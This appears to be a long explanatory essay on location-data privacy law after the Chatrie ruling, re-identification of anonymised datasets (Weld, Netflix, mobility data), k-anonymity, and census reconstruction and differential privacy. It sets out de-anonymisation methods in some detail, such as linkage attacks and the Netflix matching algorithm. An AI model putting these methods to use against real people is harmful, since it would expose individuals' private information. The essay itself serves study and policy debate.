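In effect, the government was asking to let police take some number of hours of data before the Amendment applied. The objection in footnote 9 of the opinion is that nobody could say whether the limit would be two hours, six hours, a day or six days. If it were six hours, police might ask for data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. If state and federal officers were both investigating, each might claim a full allowance.

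These are nearly the same questions Kerr had asked about the mosaic theory. He used them to argue against protecting long records when short ones had no protection, and the Court used them to argue against exempting short records when long ones were protected. Both rules need a threshold, so the difficulty of setting one counts equally against each. That difficulty gives a court no reason to choose between protecting every amount and protecting none.

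Kerr thought that Chatrie should lose. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr (2026) argued that there had been no search, mainly because Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. In a heading, he also urged the Court not to rely on the short duration of the data. The Court adopted the form of rule he had recommended in 2012 but reached the opposite result from the one he had argued for. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, he called the opinion "surprising" and suggested that people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes.

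The law firm Stevens & Lee suggests in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* that the case may bring the "practical end" of the mosaic theory. The firm reasons that if obtaining two hours of data counts as a search, courts have little reason to measure how much time the data covers. This is right for phone location data that police demand from a company. A defence lawyer doesn't need to show that the data formed a revealing pattern, and a judge doesn't need to decide whether five days of data should be treated like seven.

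The theory still matters for other tracking methods. The Court did not overrule *Knotts*, which it confined to rudimentary beepers and public roads, so judges must still decide when another method becomes too sweeping. Cameras that read licence plates are one example. A single photograph of a car on a street shows what any passer-by could see. NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, advice from the defence lawyers' association that litigated the case, cites the new ruling on short-term surveillance. But it also argues that police need a warrant for plate-reader data because the data can recreate all of a person's past movements, which is the argument of *Maynard*.

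Aggregation also supports the new rule. Kagan's main worry was that police with access to such a database would have a "virtual panopticon", a reference to Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose guards could watch every inmate. Two hours of data is protected partly because of what else the police could have taken from the database, whereas courts previously added up what the police had taken.

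### Alito's dissent

Alito, who had written the main concurrence on long-term tracking in *Jones*, dissented in *Chatrie*, and his two opinions are consistent. In 2012 he had said that four weeks of tracking was surely long enough to count as a search. In *Chatrie* he said that two hours was surely too short to expose the whole of anyone's movements. His opinion is the closest in the case to the original mosaic theory, in which the quantity of data determines whether there was a search.

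He also thought that the third-party doctrine should have settled the matter. Chatrie had turned on an optional service, and Google used the data for advertising and disclosed in its terms that it might share information with the police. Only about a third of account holders had turned the service on, which suggests that a phone works well enough without it. The majority replied that Google repeatedly prompted users to turn the service on, and warned those with Android phones that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. The prompt, it said, did not explain how often or how precisely Google would track them. It added that the one-third figure probably counts millions of users in countries such as China where the service is illegal.

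Alito is most persuasive on where the new rule stops. He admitted that a time limit creates awkward lines, but blamed *Carpenter* for them and argued that the majority had drawn one of its own. Bank records can show which churches and political groups a person gives to and whether they have seen a psychiatrist, and living without a payment card is about as hard as living without a phone. Yet under *Miller*, police can still obtain bank records without it counting as a search. The majority did not really answer his questions about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, or about how courts would classify location data from a service like Apple Pay. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* considers the ruling modest and Alito's alarm overblown, but agrees that the Court has never fully explained why location data differs from bank records.

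His own solution has a serious weakness, though. He accepted that police could often use a geofence without a warrant if it covered less than a week, which would let them list everyone who attended a clinic or a rally on a given afternoon. If the data happened to show a defendant inside a private place, he would have had the trial court exclude that portion. This would not help the people on the list who are never charged.

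### Inference and data the police already hold

Police have sometimes argued that inferring a fact is not a search. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents measured the heat coming from a house with a thermal imager. The device did not see through the walls, so the agents had to infer what was happening inside. The Supreme Court held that this was a search and rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search". It cited *Karo*, in which police had only inferred from a beeper's signal that a container was in a house.

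The government made a similar argument in *Carpenter*. It said the cell-site records deserved less protection because they were too imprecise to place Carpenter at the robberies without other evidence. The Court disagreed, quoting *Kyllo* and pointing out that the prosecution had used the records to tell the jury that he was right where the robberies were.

The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took this reasoning further in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Aircraft had photographed most of Baltimore during daylight, and people appeared in the images only as dots. The city argued that a dot identifies nobody. The court held that police conducted a search when they accessed the images, because they could deduce a person's identity from the dot's movements and other information they had.

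But these cases concern how the government obtains data. Kerr divides surveillance into acquisition, analysis, and use or disclosure, and explains that Fourth Amendment law has traditionally regulated only acquisition. Once police lawfully have information, examining it again usually doesn't count as a new search. A New Jersey court, for instance, held that looking someone up in a database of criminal records is not a search.

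The concurring opinions in *Jones* hinted that the search might lie in analysing data rather than collecting it, since "catalog" and "aggregate" describe what police do with data after they have it. Kerr saw that this would make it unclear when a search occurred, or whether one occurred at all, if the government collected a great deal of data and never combined it, or if a company collected the data and left the analysis to the police. *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle* comes closest to regulating analysis, because the court treated the use of stored images as the search. But the city's own programme had produced those images, and the lawfulness of the whole programme was in dispute.

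In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court returned to the older pattern, reasoning that police invade a person's privacy when they "acquire" the location data. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on a department that runs new software over years of arrest reports, plate scans and phone records it already holds lawfully, even though the software might reveal a person's religion or illness as surely as a month of GPS data would. The ruling also doesn't settle whether the government may buy the same data from a broker, as Just Security points out. Courts have treated acquiring data as a search because of what police could infer from it, but they have not generally treated the inference itself as a search.

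### Rules by category and rules by quantity

A warrant requirement is an input-side control on the police. After *Carpenter*, whether it applied depended on how much location data police requested, at least for periods under a week. Under *Chatrie*, police conduct a search whenever they demand any amount of a phone's location history from a company. Officers can apply that rule before seeing any data, and they can't avoid it by splitting one request into several. The rule also remains useful as algorithms improve and more can be inferred from each location point.

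The drawback is that the rule's coverage doesn't closely match what the data reveals. The rule covers two hours that someone spent parked outside a supermarket, but not years of bank statements. This mismatch matters more because the categories overlap, since a list of card payments with times and shop addresses is a partial record of where someone has been. Police who need a warrant to get a suspect's location from Google may be able to reconstruct much of it from purchases without one. A rule based on quantity could in principle cover such combinations, but only if someone could define the threshold.

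Even where the rule applies, police can still get the data with a valid warrant. The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether this warrant was valid. Jackson and Sotomayor thought it was not, at least in the second and third rounds, because it let officers choose whom to investigate further without a magistrate's approval. The Fifth Circuit considers all geofence warrants unconstitutional. Even if the warrant is found invalid, Chatrie may gain nothing, because courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. Carpenter lost on the same ground after winning in the Supreme Court. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says the good-faith exception will almost certainly apply to Chatrie.

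Google had already gone further in July 2025 by moving Location History from its own servers to users' devices. It says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data, which it no longer holds. But the change protects only Google's records. The UNC School of Government points to the Starbucks app, which collects precise locations under a privacy notice that sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep them.

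Police who want location data from Starbucks will now normally need a warrant. The requirement is less clear for non-location records that reveal as much. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) is preparing lawyers to challenge warrants that require a company to identify everyone who typed a certain phrase into a search engine or an AI chatbot.

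## Naming people in datasets stripped of names

The location tracks that Google first gave the police in *Chatrie* had no names on them, but some could still have identified their owners. Organisations that share medical, film or phone records also often delete the names and keep the rest. How well this works depends on how many people the remaining details fit and whether an outsider has records with names to compare them with.

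### A governor's hospital records

In the 1990s the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission, which handled health insurance for state employees, gave researchers hospital data on about 135,000 patients. It removed names and addresses but kept each patient's postal code, date of birth and sex. William Weld, the governor, assured the public that this protected patients' privacy. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, searched the data for his record.

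Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, where Governor Weld lived. It gave every voter's name and address, along with the birth date, sex and postal code that also appeared in the medical records. Her method, now called a linkage attack, finds rows that agree on every column two files share, then copies the name from one file to the other. *Broken Promises of Privacy* (Ohm, 2010) reports that six people in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his postal code. Sweeney sent the governor's diagnoses and prescriptions to his office.

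Sweeney uses the term quasi-identifier for a set of details that together fit one person or very few. She estimated from the 1990 census that postal code, birth date and sex probably single out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million people.

Golle's estimate of 63% used the 2000 census, but he got 61% when he repeated the calculation for 1990, so the ten years between the censuses don't explain the gap between his estimate and Sweeney's. He lacked the details of Sweeney's method and could only guess at the cause. It may be that the full 1990 count can't be searched by postal code and a smaller sample groups ages into five-year bands. Golle's figure is safer to use because he published enough of his method for others to repeat it.

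Both estimates measure how many people are unique, but naming a unique person also requires a list that includes their name. Sweeney's team later tried the method on the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers share their DNA and health information. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that 579 of the 1,130 profiles they reviewed gave all three details. The team put names to 241 of those, and the project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, counting nicknames as matches. The team therefore correctly named only about 40% of the 579, presumably because many volunteers were missing from the lists the team searched.

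### Eight film ratings

Unlike birth dates and postal codes, film ratings don't look like identifying details. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published 100 million ratings from 480,189 subscribers, about an eighth of its customers. It offered $1 million for a better way to predict what people would like. Netflix said that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find their own records, because it had released only a sample and altered some of the data.

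Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this was wrong. Their algorithm starts with a few films that the target has seen, with rough scores and dates, and compares them with every record in the file. A record earns points for each film on which its score and date are close to the target's. The algorithm multiplies those points by a weight

w = 1 / log(n)

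where n is the number of subscribers who rated the film. A match on a film that 100 people rated therefore counts two and a half times as much as a match on a film that 100,000 people rated.

Rare films get more weight because they rule out more people. Learning that someone rated the obscure film narrows 480,189 subscribers to 100, which gives about 12.2 of the roughly 19 bits needed to single out one subscriber. The popular film gives only 2.3 bits. Most people have seen something obscure, since 90% of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the 500 most popular.

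The algorithm also has to avoid naming the wrong person when the target isn't in the published sample. It declares a match only if the best record's score exceeds the second-best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this rule by deleting a target's record and running the search again, and the algorithm usually found no match.

| What the attacker knows | Records singled out |
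|---|---|
| 8 ratings (2 may be wrong), with dates within 14 days | 99% |
| 2 ratings, with dates within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 ratings of films outside the top 500 (2 may be wrong), no dates | 84% |

These percentages measure how distinctive the records are, not how many subscribers a stranger could name, because the researchers drew the attacker's knowledge from the Netflix file itself. For a more realistic test, they used the public ratings of a few dozen people on IMDb, a film website. For two of these people, the best-matching Netflix records were 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next candidate. For nearly all the others, the gap was no more than 2. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

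If the matches were right, the Netflix file showed how one of these people had rated political documentaries and films about Jesus, which his public ratings did not reveal. The damage could also last, because if he later discussed the same films from an anonymous account elsewhere, anyone with the old file could connect that account to him.

### Four points on a map

Location records are at least as distinctive. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of phone data that located 1.5 million people by the hour, to the nearest phone mast. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them.

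Blurring the data helps little. De Montjoye's group found that uniqueness falls roughly as the one-tenth power of resolution, so making the data ten times coarser reduces uniqueness by only about a fifth. The 95% figure varies from place to place. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research Using Mobile Phone Location Data* gives nearly 75% for four points in Shenzhen, China, levelling off near 80% with more points. These figures may be lower because many people there used their phones less.

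An attacker still has to learn the four points from some source, which can be hard to foresee. New York released a file of taxi trips with badly disguised cab numbers. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* recounts that paparazzi photographs often show a cab's number, so anyone could use the photographs to find celebrities' trips in the file.

### Deleting a list, or hiding in a group

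The Weld case influenced the privacy rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The rule's "safe harbour" lets hospitals treat data as de-identified once they have removed 18 kinds of identifier. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) lists them all, including names, phone numbers, full-face photographs, all dates tied to the patient except the year, and all but the first three digits of the postal code. Those three digits must also be removed if the area they cover has 20,000 people or fewer. Alternatively, a statistical expert can de-identify the data another way and document that the risk of re-identification is very low.

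The rule on dates is particularly effective. Golle estimated that Sweeney's three details single out 63% of Americans, but only 4.2% if the full birth date is replaced with the month and year, and 0.2% if only the year is given. Weld's record would have described a man born in 1945 and living in an area with many thousands of residents.

But a fixed list of identifiers covers only the details its drafters thought of. Diagnoses and procedures stay in the file, and a rare one may help identify a patient, as an obscure film can help identify a viewer. In Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, Sweeney points out that any unique combination of details can identify someone if it appears in both the de-identified file and one with names.

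K-anonymity sets a target instead of a list. A file is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it belongs to at least k records, so an attacker who looks for one person always finds k candidates. Publishers usually get there by blurring values or deleting them. This invented file is 3-anonymous:

| Postal code | Year of birth | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 021xx | 1940–1949 | M | Heart disease |
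| 021xx | 1940–1949 | M | Heart disease |
| 021xx | 1940–1949 | M | Heart disease |
| 021xx | 1960–1969 | F | Asthma |
| 021xx | 1960–1969 | F | Diabetes |
| 021xx | 1960–1969 | F | Influenza |

Suppose a neighbour knows that a man born in 1945 is in the file. The neighbour can't tell which of the first three rows is his, but all three give the same diagnosis, so the neighbour learns it anyway. This is attribute inference without re-identification, and by Dalenius's test the file has disclosed the man's illness completely. The women in the other group are better protected because their diagnoses differ. A publisher can require varied diagnoses in each group, but this means blurring the data more.

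K-anonymity also requires the publisher to decide in advance which columns an attacker might know. In the Netflix data, any film could be one of those columns. Most subscribers had no close match in the file, so grouping even two of them would have required erasing many of their ratings.

### Is a match an identification?

Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from the Weld case. The voter list covered only about 55% of Cambridge's population. A man who looks unique on such a list may have an unregistered neighbour with the same date of birth, in which case the match has at most a 50% chance of being right. Barth-Jones (2012) calculates in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* that there was a 62% chance that Weld's date of birth was unique among the 174 men aged 50 in his postal code in 2000.

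In his view, the news coverage made the match certain. Weld had collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and the coverage included the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis of influenza. An attacker usually has no such information and may not know whether the target is in the dataset.

This is a good argument against treating Weld as a typical patient. It is less reassuring about de-identification, because it means a newspaper story could replace the voter list. Removing Weld's birth date would not have protected him if his admission date and diagnosis had stayed in the data.

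The general form of the objection is that being unique in a sample is not the same as being identified. Suppose an insurer publishes 1,000 of its 100,000 records, and an employer finds exactly one that fits an employee. The insurer can say that the record may belong to any of the other 99,000 people. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, set out to calculate how likely that is. If a randomly chosen person has a given combination of details with probability p, the chance that a matching record is unique in a population of n people is

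ξ = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

Estimating p is hard for combinations that appear once in the sample or not at all. The model calculates it from how common each value is and how strongly the attributes are related, as sex and breast cancer are. The model was trained on 1% samples of US census data. About 5% of the records to which it gave a more than 95% chance of being unique were not unique.

The model estimates a 58% chance that Weld was unique, close to Barth-Jones's figure, but a 77% chance that Sweeney identified the right man. The second number is higher because a guess between two or three candidates is sometimes correct. If the file had also listed that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%. With 15 demographic attributes, the model predicts that 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique.

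So an incomplete file offers little deniability if it is detailed enough. An employer or blackmailer may not need certainty anyway. The 99.98% figure doesn't cover how an attacker would get 15 accurate attributes with a name attached. That may be fairly easy for a company that trades in data. Rocher and colleagues mention that the broker Experian sold access to a de-identified file with 248 attributes per household on 120 million Americans, and a firm that compiles such a file presumably has the names too.

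The sceptics' best evidence comes from El Emam's group, which found 14 published re-identification attacks up to October 2010. The attacks re-identified 26% of records on average, and 34% in health data. But only two of the 14 targeted data that had been de-identified to an existing standard. The US health department commissioned one of those two to test the safe harbour, and it correctly re-identified 2 of 15,000 records, or 0.013%. Neither the Weld file nor the Netflix file would have met the standard.

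One test is weak evidence to base a policy on. It measured one attack with the auxiliary information available at the time, and a low average can hide a high risk for someone whose accident was reported in the local paper. El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to judge de-identification, and that unpublished attacks could move the averages either way. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) later disclosed in *Correction* that all four of them consult on de-identification and that El Emam had founded a company in the field. These interests don't change the count of attacks, but readers should have known about them.

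Narayanan and Felten go too far the other way in *No silver bullet* when they argue that no evidence shows de-identification works. A re-identification rate of two in 15,000 is evidence that the safe harbour stopped one realistic attack. The record is worse for data that agencies merely described as de-identified. Rocher and colleagues report that the Australian Department of Health released medical records for 10% of the population in 2016, and that researchers re-identified them six weeks later.

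### What happens as datasets grow

Researchers usually test identification methods on small groups, but picking one face out of a million is harder than picking it out of a hundred. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) model how fast the success rate, which they call correctness, falls as the population grows. Correctness is the share of people in a population whom a technique identifies correctly. Someone who shares their details with two others counts as one third of a correct identification, since an attacker has to guess among three people.

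The formula has two parameters: entropy, which is the average information in the details, measured in bits, and tail complexity, which describes how much of the population has rare combinations of details. Measuring the share of people identified at two group sizes is enough to fit the formula. If a method identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000, the formula predicts that it will identify about 21% in a group of 10,000.

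The second parameter matters because the number of bits alone can be badly misleading. The usual rule is that 33 bits are enough to single out anyone on Earth. In this model, details containing 40 bits of information identify 99% of the world's population if rare combinations thin out quickly, but only 45% if there is a long tail of them.

The team checked the formula against 476 curves from real and simulated data. Its predictions for a population ten times larger than the one measured were typically off by about 5 percentage points for matching on exact details and 10 for machine-learning methods such as face recognition.

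They then extended some of the curves to the whole world. The accuracy of identification by writing style fell quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people, though that forecast used an older method than the language models that can now identify some authors. A face-recognition system from Google was forecast to pick the right person from 7.53 billion faces 62% of the time. That figure has a wide margin of error, because the underlying test used a million faces and the forecast extends it about 7,500-fold. When the team extrapolated results for machine-learning methods only 1,000-fold, the typical error was 23 points.

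The number of people exposed can rise even as the success rate falls. With a long tail of rare combinations, the model predicts that the number of unique people keeps rising as the population grows, while their share shrinks.

### Useful or anonymous

Ohm concluded from the early attacks that data can be useful or perfectly anonymous, but never both. This is literally true, because Dwork and Naor's proof implies that any useful release will help some observer who has the right auxiliary information. But the claim depends largely on the word "perfectly". HIPAA requires only that the risk of identification be very low, and a safe-harbour file can still show which illnesses people get at which ages.

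How much usefulness a publisher must give up for a given reduction in risk depends on the data. Few medical studies need the exact day of birth, and removing it protects nearly everyone from Sweeney's original attack. The film ratings were harder to protect because contestants needed each subscriber's individual pattern of tastes, which was also what identified people. Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that adding enough noise to hide subscribers would have ruined the data for the contest.

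Location data is more like Netflix ratings than birthdays. *YJMob100K*, an open dataset from 2024, follows 100,000 phone users in a Japanese city over 75 days. Its publishers rounded positions to 500-metre squares and times to half-hours, and withheld the city and the dates. Researchers can still use it to study how people move. But half-hours are finer than the hourly records in de Montjoye's study, so many of the traces are probably still unique. The protection comes mainly from withholding the city and dates, because without them an outsider can't easily match a known visit to the file. Even this protection is fragile, since *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* shows that the pattern of movement can reveal the city.

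Ohm's claim is therefore a fair warning about detailed files that anyone can download, but it applies less to data that stays under someone's control. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text data for health research?* finds no published method of re-identification for settings that prevent users from linking in other data and restrict access to approved researchers. El Emam's group recommends adding a contract that forbids attempts to re-identify anyone. European law still regulates records that lack names but might be traceable, and an agency can publish statistics with differential privacy instead of releasing the records. None of these measures can retrieve a file like the Netflix ratings once people have copied it.

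## The US census: reconstructed records and differential privacy

Federal law forbids the US Census Bureau to publish anything that would identify a person's answers. For decades, the Bureau relied on publishing totals, which contain no individual records for outsiders to match against a voter list. To limit the risk of identification, it released individual records from the 2010 census only as a 10% sample, with no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. But it also published tables for single census blocks, some of which have one resident.

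Totals can reveal facts about individuals because anyone can subtract one total from another. Suppose a company reports in March that 6 of its 40 employees have a disability, and in April that 7 of 41 do. Anyone who knows that the only change was Maria joining can work out that she has a disability. This is called a differencing attack, and a rule against publishing small groups wouldn't stop it, because both groups are large.

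### From tables back to records

Database reconstruction combines many tables to recover the records behind them. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, begin with a block in Yankton, South Dakota. The description of its only resident is split across three tables: one shows that he is White, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic.

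Solving larger blocks requires a computer. The block tables distinguish 2 sexes, 38 age groups, 63 combinations of race, and 2 ethnicities (Hispanic or not), which makes 9,576 possible kinds of resident. The unknowns are the numbers of residents of each kind in the block, and each must be a whole number. Every published count supplies an equation, because certain unknowns must add up to it. Commercial optimisation software then searches for a set of records that satisfies all the equations.

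Only one set of records fits the census tables for one Alabama block of 16 people. The tables show one man aged 67 to 69 and one White man in that age group, so they must be the same man. An attacker who knows that a 68-year-old man lives there learns that the census recorded him as White. The three women aged 55 to 59 are a little safer, because one is White and two are Black, and age group alone doesn't show which woman is White.

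Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim had proved in 2003 that the problem is general. They considered a database that holds a secret yes or no for each of n people and reports how many people in any chosen group said yes. If every answer is off by much less than the square root of n, an attacker who asks about enough random groups can recover nearly the whole database. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so errors of two or three people per answer offer almost no protection. To prevent this, a publisher has to give fewer answers or less accurate ones.

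### The Bureau's attack on its own census

The 2010 census produced more than 150 billion statistics about 308.7 million people. Abowd's group used about 5 billion of these, from 34 of the 180 sets of tables. All of the group's members were Census Bureau employees or contractors when they did the work. They published their latest results in the Harvard Data Science Review in September 2025.

Of the reconstructed records, 91.9% matched a real one on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity. Only 46.6% matched on exact age as well, mainly because the block tables give most adults' ages in groups. For 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, the software proved that only one set of records fits the tables. An attacker can run this check without secret data, and so can tell which blocks were reconstructed exactly.

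The reconstructed records called "exactly right" match the Bureau's file, which can differ from people's real answers because the Bureau swapped some households with others elsewhere before making the tables. The swapped file agreed with the real answers for 96.4% of people, but for only 74% in blocks with fewer than ten residents.

The rebuilt records had no names, so the group added them with a linkage attack like Sweeney's. They used lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates that the Bureau had bought from four companies around 2010. When a list entry and a rebuilt record had the same block, sex and age, they attached the record's race and ethnicity to the name, and then checked the result against the confidential answers.

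The attack produced 166.1 million matches this way, of which 68.5 million (41%) were correct. The lists were poor, since only 37% of their entries agreed with the census on block, sex and age group. To simulate an attacker with perfect lists, the group repeated the test with addresses, sexes and ages from the census itself. This time 208.5 million of 267.8 million matches (78%) were correct, covering about three-quarters of the people whom the Bureau could track by name.

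### How much of this was guessing?

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, argued that most of the matches in an earlier version of the experiment were due to chance. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of random age and sex and found that a randomly chosen age and sex matched someone in the block 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right for 77.8% of people. Together, these guesses would match 40.9% of the time, compared with the 46.5% the Bureau had reported.

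Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, skipped the reconstruction and guessed that each person had the most common race and ethnicity in their block. The guesses had an average precision of 75% for 98% of people, even with data the Bureau had protected by its new method.

The Bureau's latest figures support the critics on the national totals. With the commercial lists, guessing the most common race and ethnicity had a precision of 45.9%, higher than the attack's 41.2%. The 68.5 million confirmed matches are therefore poor evidence of harm, because an attacker could have done as well without reconstructing anything.

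A guess based on the majority is almost always wrong about people in the minority. Abowd's group looked at 3.4 million people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common in their block, who were the only person of their sex and age group there, and whose block had only one possible reconstruction. With perfect lists, the attack produced matches for 2.4 million of them, and 95% of those matches were right. Guessing the most common answer was right for 2.5%, and guessing in proportion to the block's mix was right for 20%. The attack depended on these people's own census answers, because if they had not been counted, the tables would have contained no such record to find.

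This is convincing evidence that the 2010 tables leaked confidential information. It is less clear how many people an outsider could have exposed. With the commercial lists, the attack was correct for 560,000 people in this group, or less than 0.2% of the population. Its precision was again 95%, but the calculation selects people using their true blocks and answers, which a real attacker would not have.

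Muralidhar (2022) argued instead, in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so no single one proves anything. That is wrong for the 97 million people in blocks where only one reconstruction fits. Nationwide, any reconstruction that fits the tables differs from the file they were made from in no more than 20.1% of records, when ages are compared by group. Dick, Dwork and colleagues, in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, also found a way to rank reconstructed records by how likely they are to be real, so an attacker can start with the likeliest ones.

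Ruggles and Van Riper also doubt that anyone would bother reconstructing census records, since the census asks few sensitive questions and much of the information is in voter or property records. This is a fair point about age and sex. But Abowd's group chose race and ethnicity only as an illustration, and the 2010 tables also covered household relationships, which could reveal a same-sex marriage or an adopted child. *The Risk of Linked Census Data to Transgender Youth* simulates linking the 2010 and 2020 censuses in Texas to find children whose recorded sex changed, and estimates that 1,424 are at risk.

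### A limit on what one record can change

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, takes the second way out of Dinur and Nissim's problem, less accurate answers. Let D and D′ be two databases that are identical except for one person's record. A randomised publishing method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

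Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0, the result cannot depend on anyone's record, so it is useless. At ε = 0.5, changing one person's record can make any given result at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely.

One way to achieve this for a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.5, the noise is between −6 and 6 about 95% of the time. Noise of that size barely changes a count of 10,000 but can be larger than a count of 5. The company's counts of 6 and 7 employees with a disability might be reported as 9 and 4, and subtracting them would reveal little about Maria.

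Suppose an attacker knows every employee's record except Maria's and thinks there is a 10% chance that she has a disability. The odds are 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two possibilities. For one release at ε = 0.5, differential privacy caps that ratio at about 1.65, so the odds rise to at most 0.183, which is a probability of 0.183/1.183, or about 15.5%. A release could also lower the probability, but not below 6.3%. Unlike k-anonymity's protection, this limit holds even when the attacker knows every record but one.

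Each further release with fresh noise can multiply the odds again, so the values of ε add up.

| Releases at ε = 0.5 | Total ε | Odds can grow by a factor of | A 10% belief can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 15.5% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 23.2% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 45.1% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 148 | 94.3% |

These are upper limits, and an attacker will often learn less. But someone who averages ten noisy versions of the same count cancels out much of the noise. An agency therefore has to choose a total ε, often called a privacy budget, and divide it among everything it publishes.

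### What a population reveals about one person

Differential privacy doesn't satisfy Dalenius's test. Dwork and Naor proved that no useful release can always satisfy it, because someone may have other information that reveals a fact about a person when combined with the release. In *Differential Privacy*, Dwork instead proposes measuring how much taking part in a database adds to a person's risk.

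Differential privacy therefore compares a release that uses a person's record with one that does not. The average height of Lithuanian women is practically the same whether or not Terry Gross is in the data, so an agency may publish the average, even though it can still reveal her height.

Abowd's group gives the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of the 20,463 people in the 2020 census were White. Anyone who knows that a woman lives there can guess with 96.7% confidence that she is White, whether or not she filled in the form. The Bureau doesn't count this as a breach, since preventing it would mean hiding the county's racial make-up.

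The distinction is harder to apply to small groups. Francis found that he could infer race and ethnicity with virtually 100% precision for 11% of people, because everyone in their block gave the same answers. Such a pattern is a fact about the population in a county of 20,000, but in a block of ten it is mostly about the person's own family and neighbours. The formal guarantee also weakens when several people share a fact. If five housemates share a secret, five records contain it and the limit rises from ε to 5ε.

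A differentially private study could show that residents of one postal code have unusually high rates of heart disease, and an insurer could then charge all of them more, including those who refused to take part. Adding more noise would prevent this only by hiding the finding. A use restriction, such as a ban on setting premiums by postal code, would prevent the higher charges and leave the finding available to doctors.

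### The 2020 census and its errors

The Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. To test the new system, Abowd's group applied it to the 2010 answers and repeated their attack. They also tested randomly swapping 5% and 50% of homes. The last column of the table covers the 3.4 million exposed people described above and assumes an attacker with perfect lists.

| Protection for the 2010 answers | Rebuilt records that match a real one, by age group | Precision for the exposed group |
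|---|---|---|
| As published in 2010 | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| 5% of homes swapped | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| 50% of homes swapped | 62.6% | 77.9% |
| 2020 system | 36.6% | 21.8% |

Under the 2020 system, the attack did hardly better than guessing in proportion to the block's mix, which was right 20.2% of the time. Swapping the records of half the country's homes gave much weaker protection than the 2020 system and, on most measures, far less accurate statistics.

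These tests matter because the formal guarantee was weak. The Bureau set ε at 17.14 for the redistricting data on people, which in principle would let an attacker go from a 10% suspicion to near certainty. That figure bounds the worst-case privacy loss from all those tables together, so it doesn't mean that such an attack exists. But the evidence that the system protects people comes mostly from its performance against known attacks, and a better attack could weaken that evidence.

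The noise added for privacy makes census counts less accurate for small places. In *When Privacy Protection Goes Wrong*, Ruggles (2024) objects that the system adds deliberate error to every population count below the state level, including those for cities and counties. Full Stack Economics' *Why the 2020 census has 9 fake people in a single house* describes a house with five or fewer residents that the census reported as having 14. When Francis compared noisy and original block counts from 2010, most differed by less than 10, an error that would be serious for a village but trivial for a city.

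Columbia Gorge News reports that the noise also tends to raise rural counts and lower urban ones. A likely reason is that the Bureau doesn't publish negative populations. Correcting negative counts raises the totals for the smallest places, and since state totals are fixed, the counts for larger places must fall.

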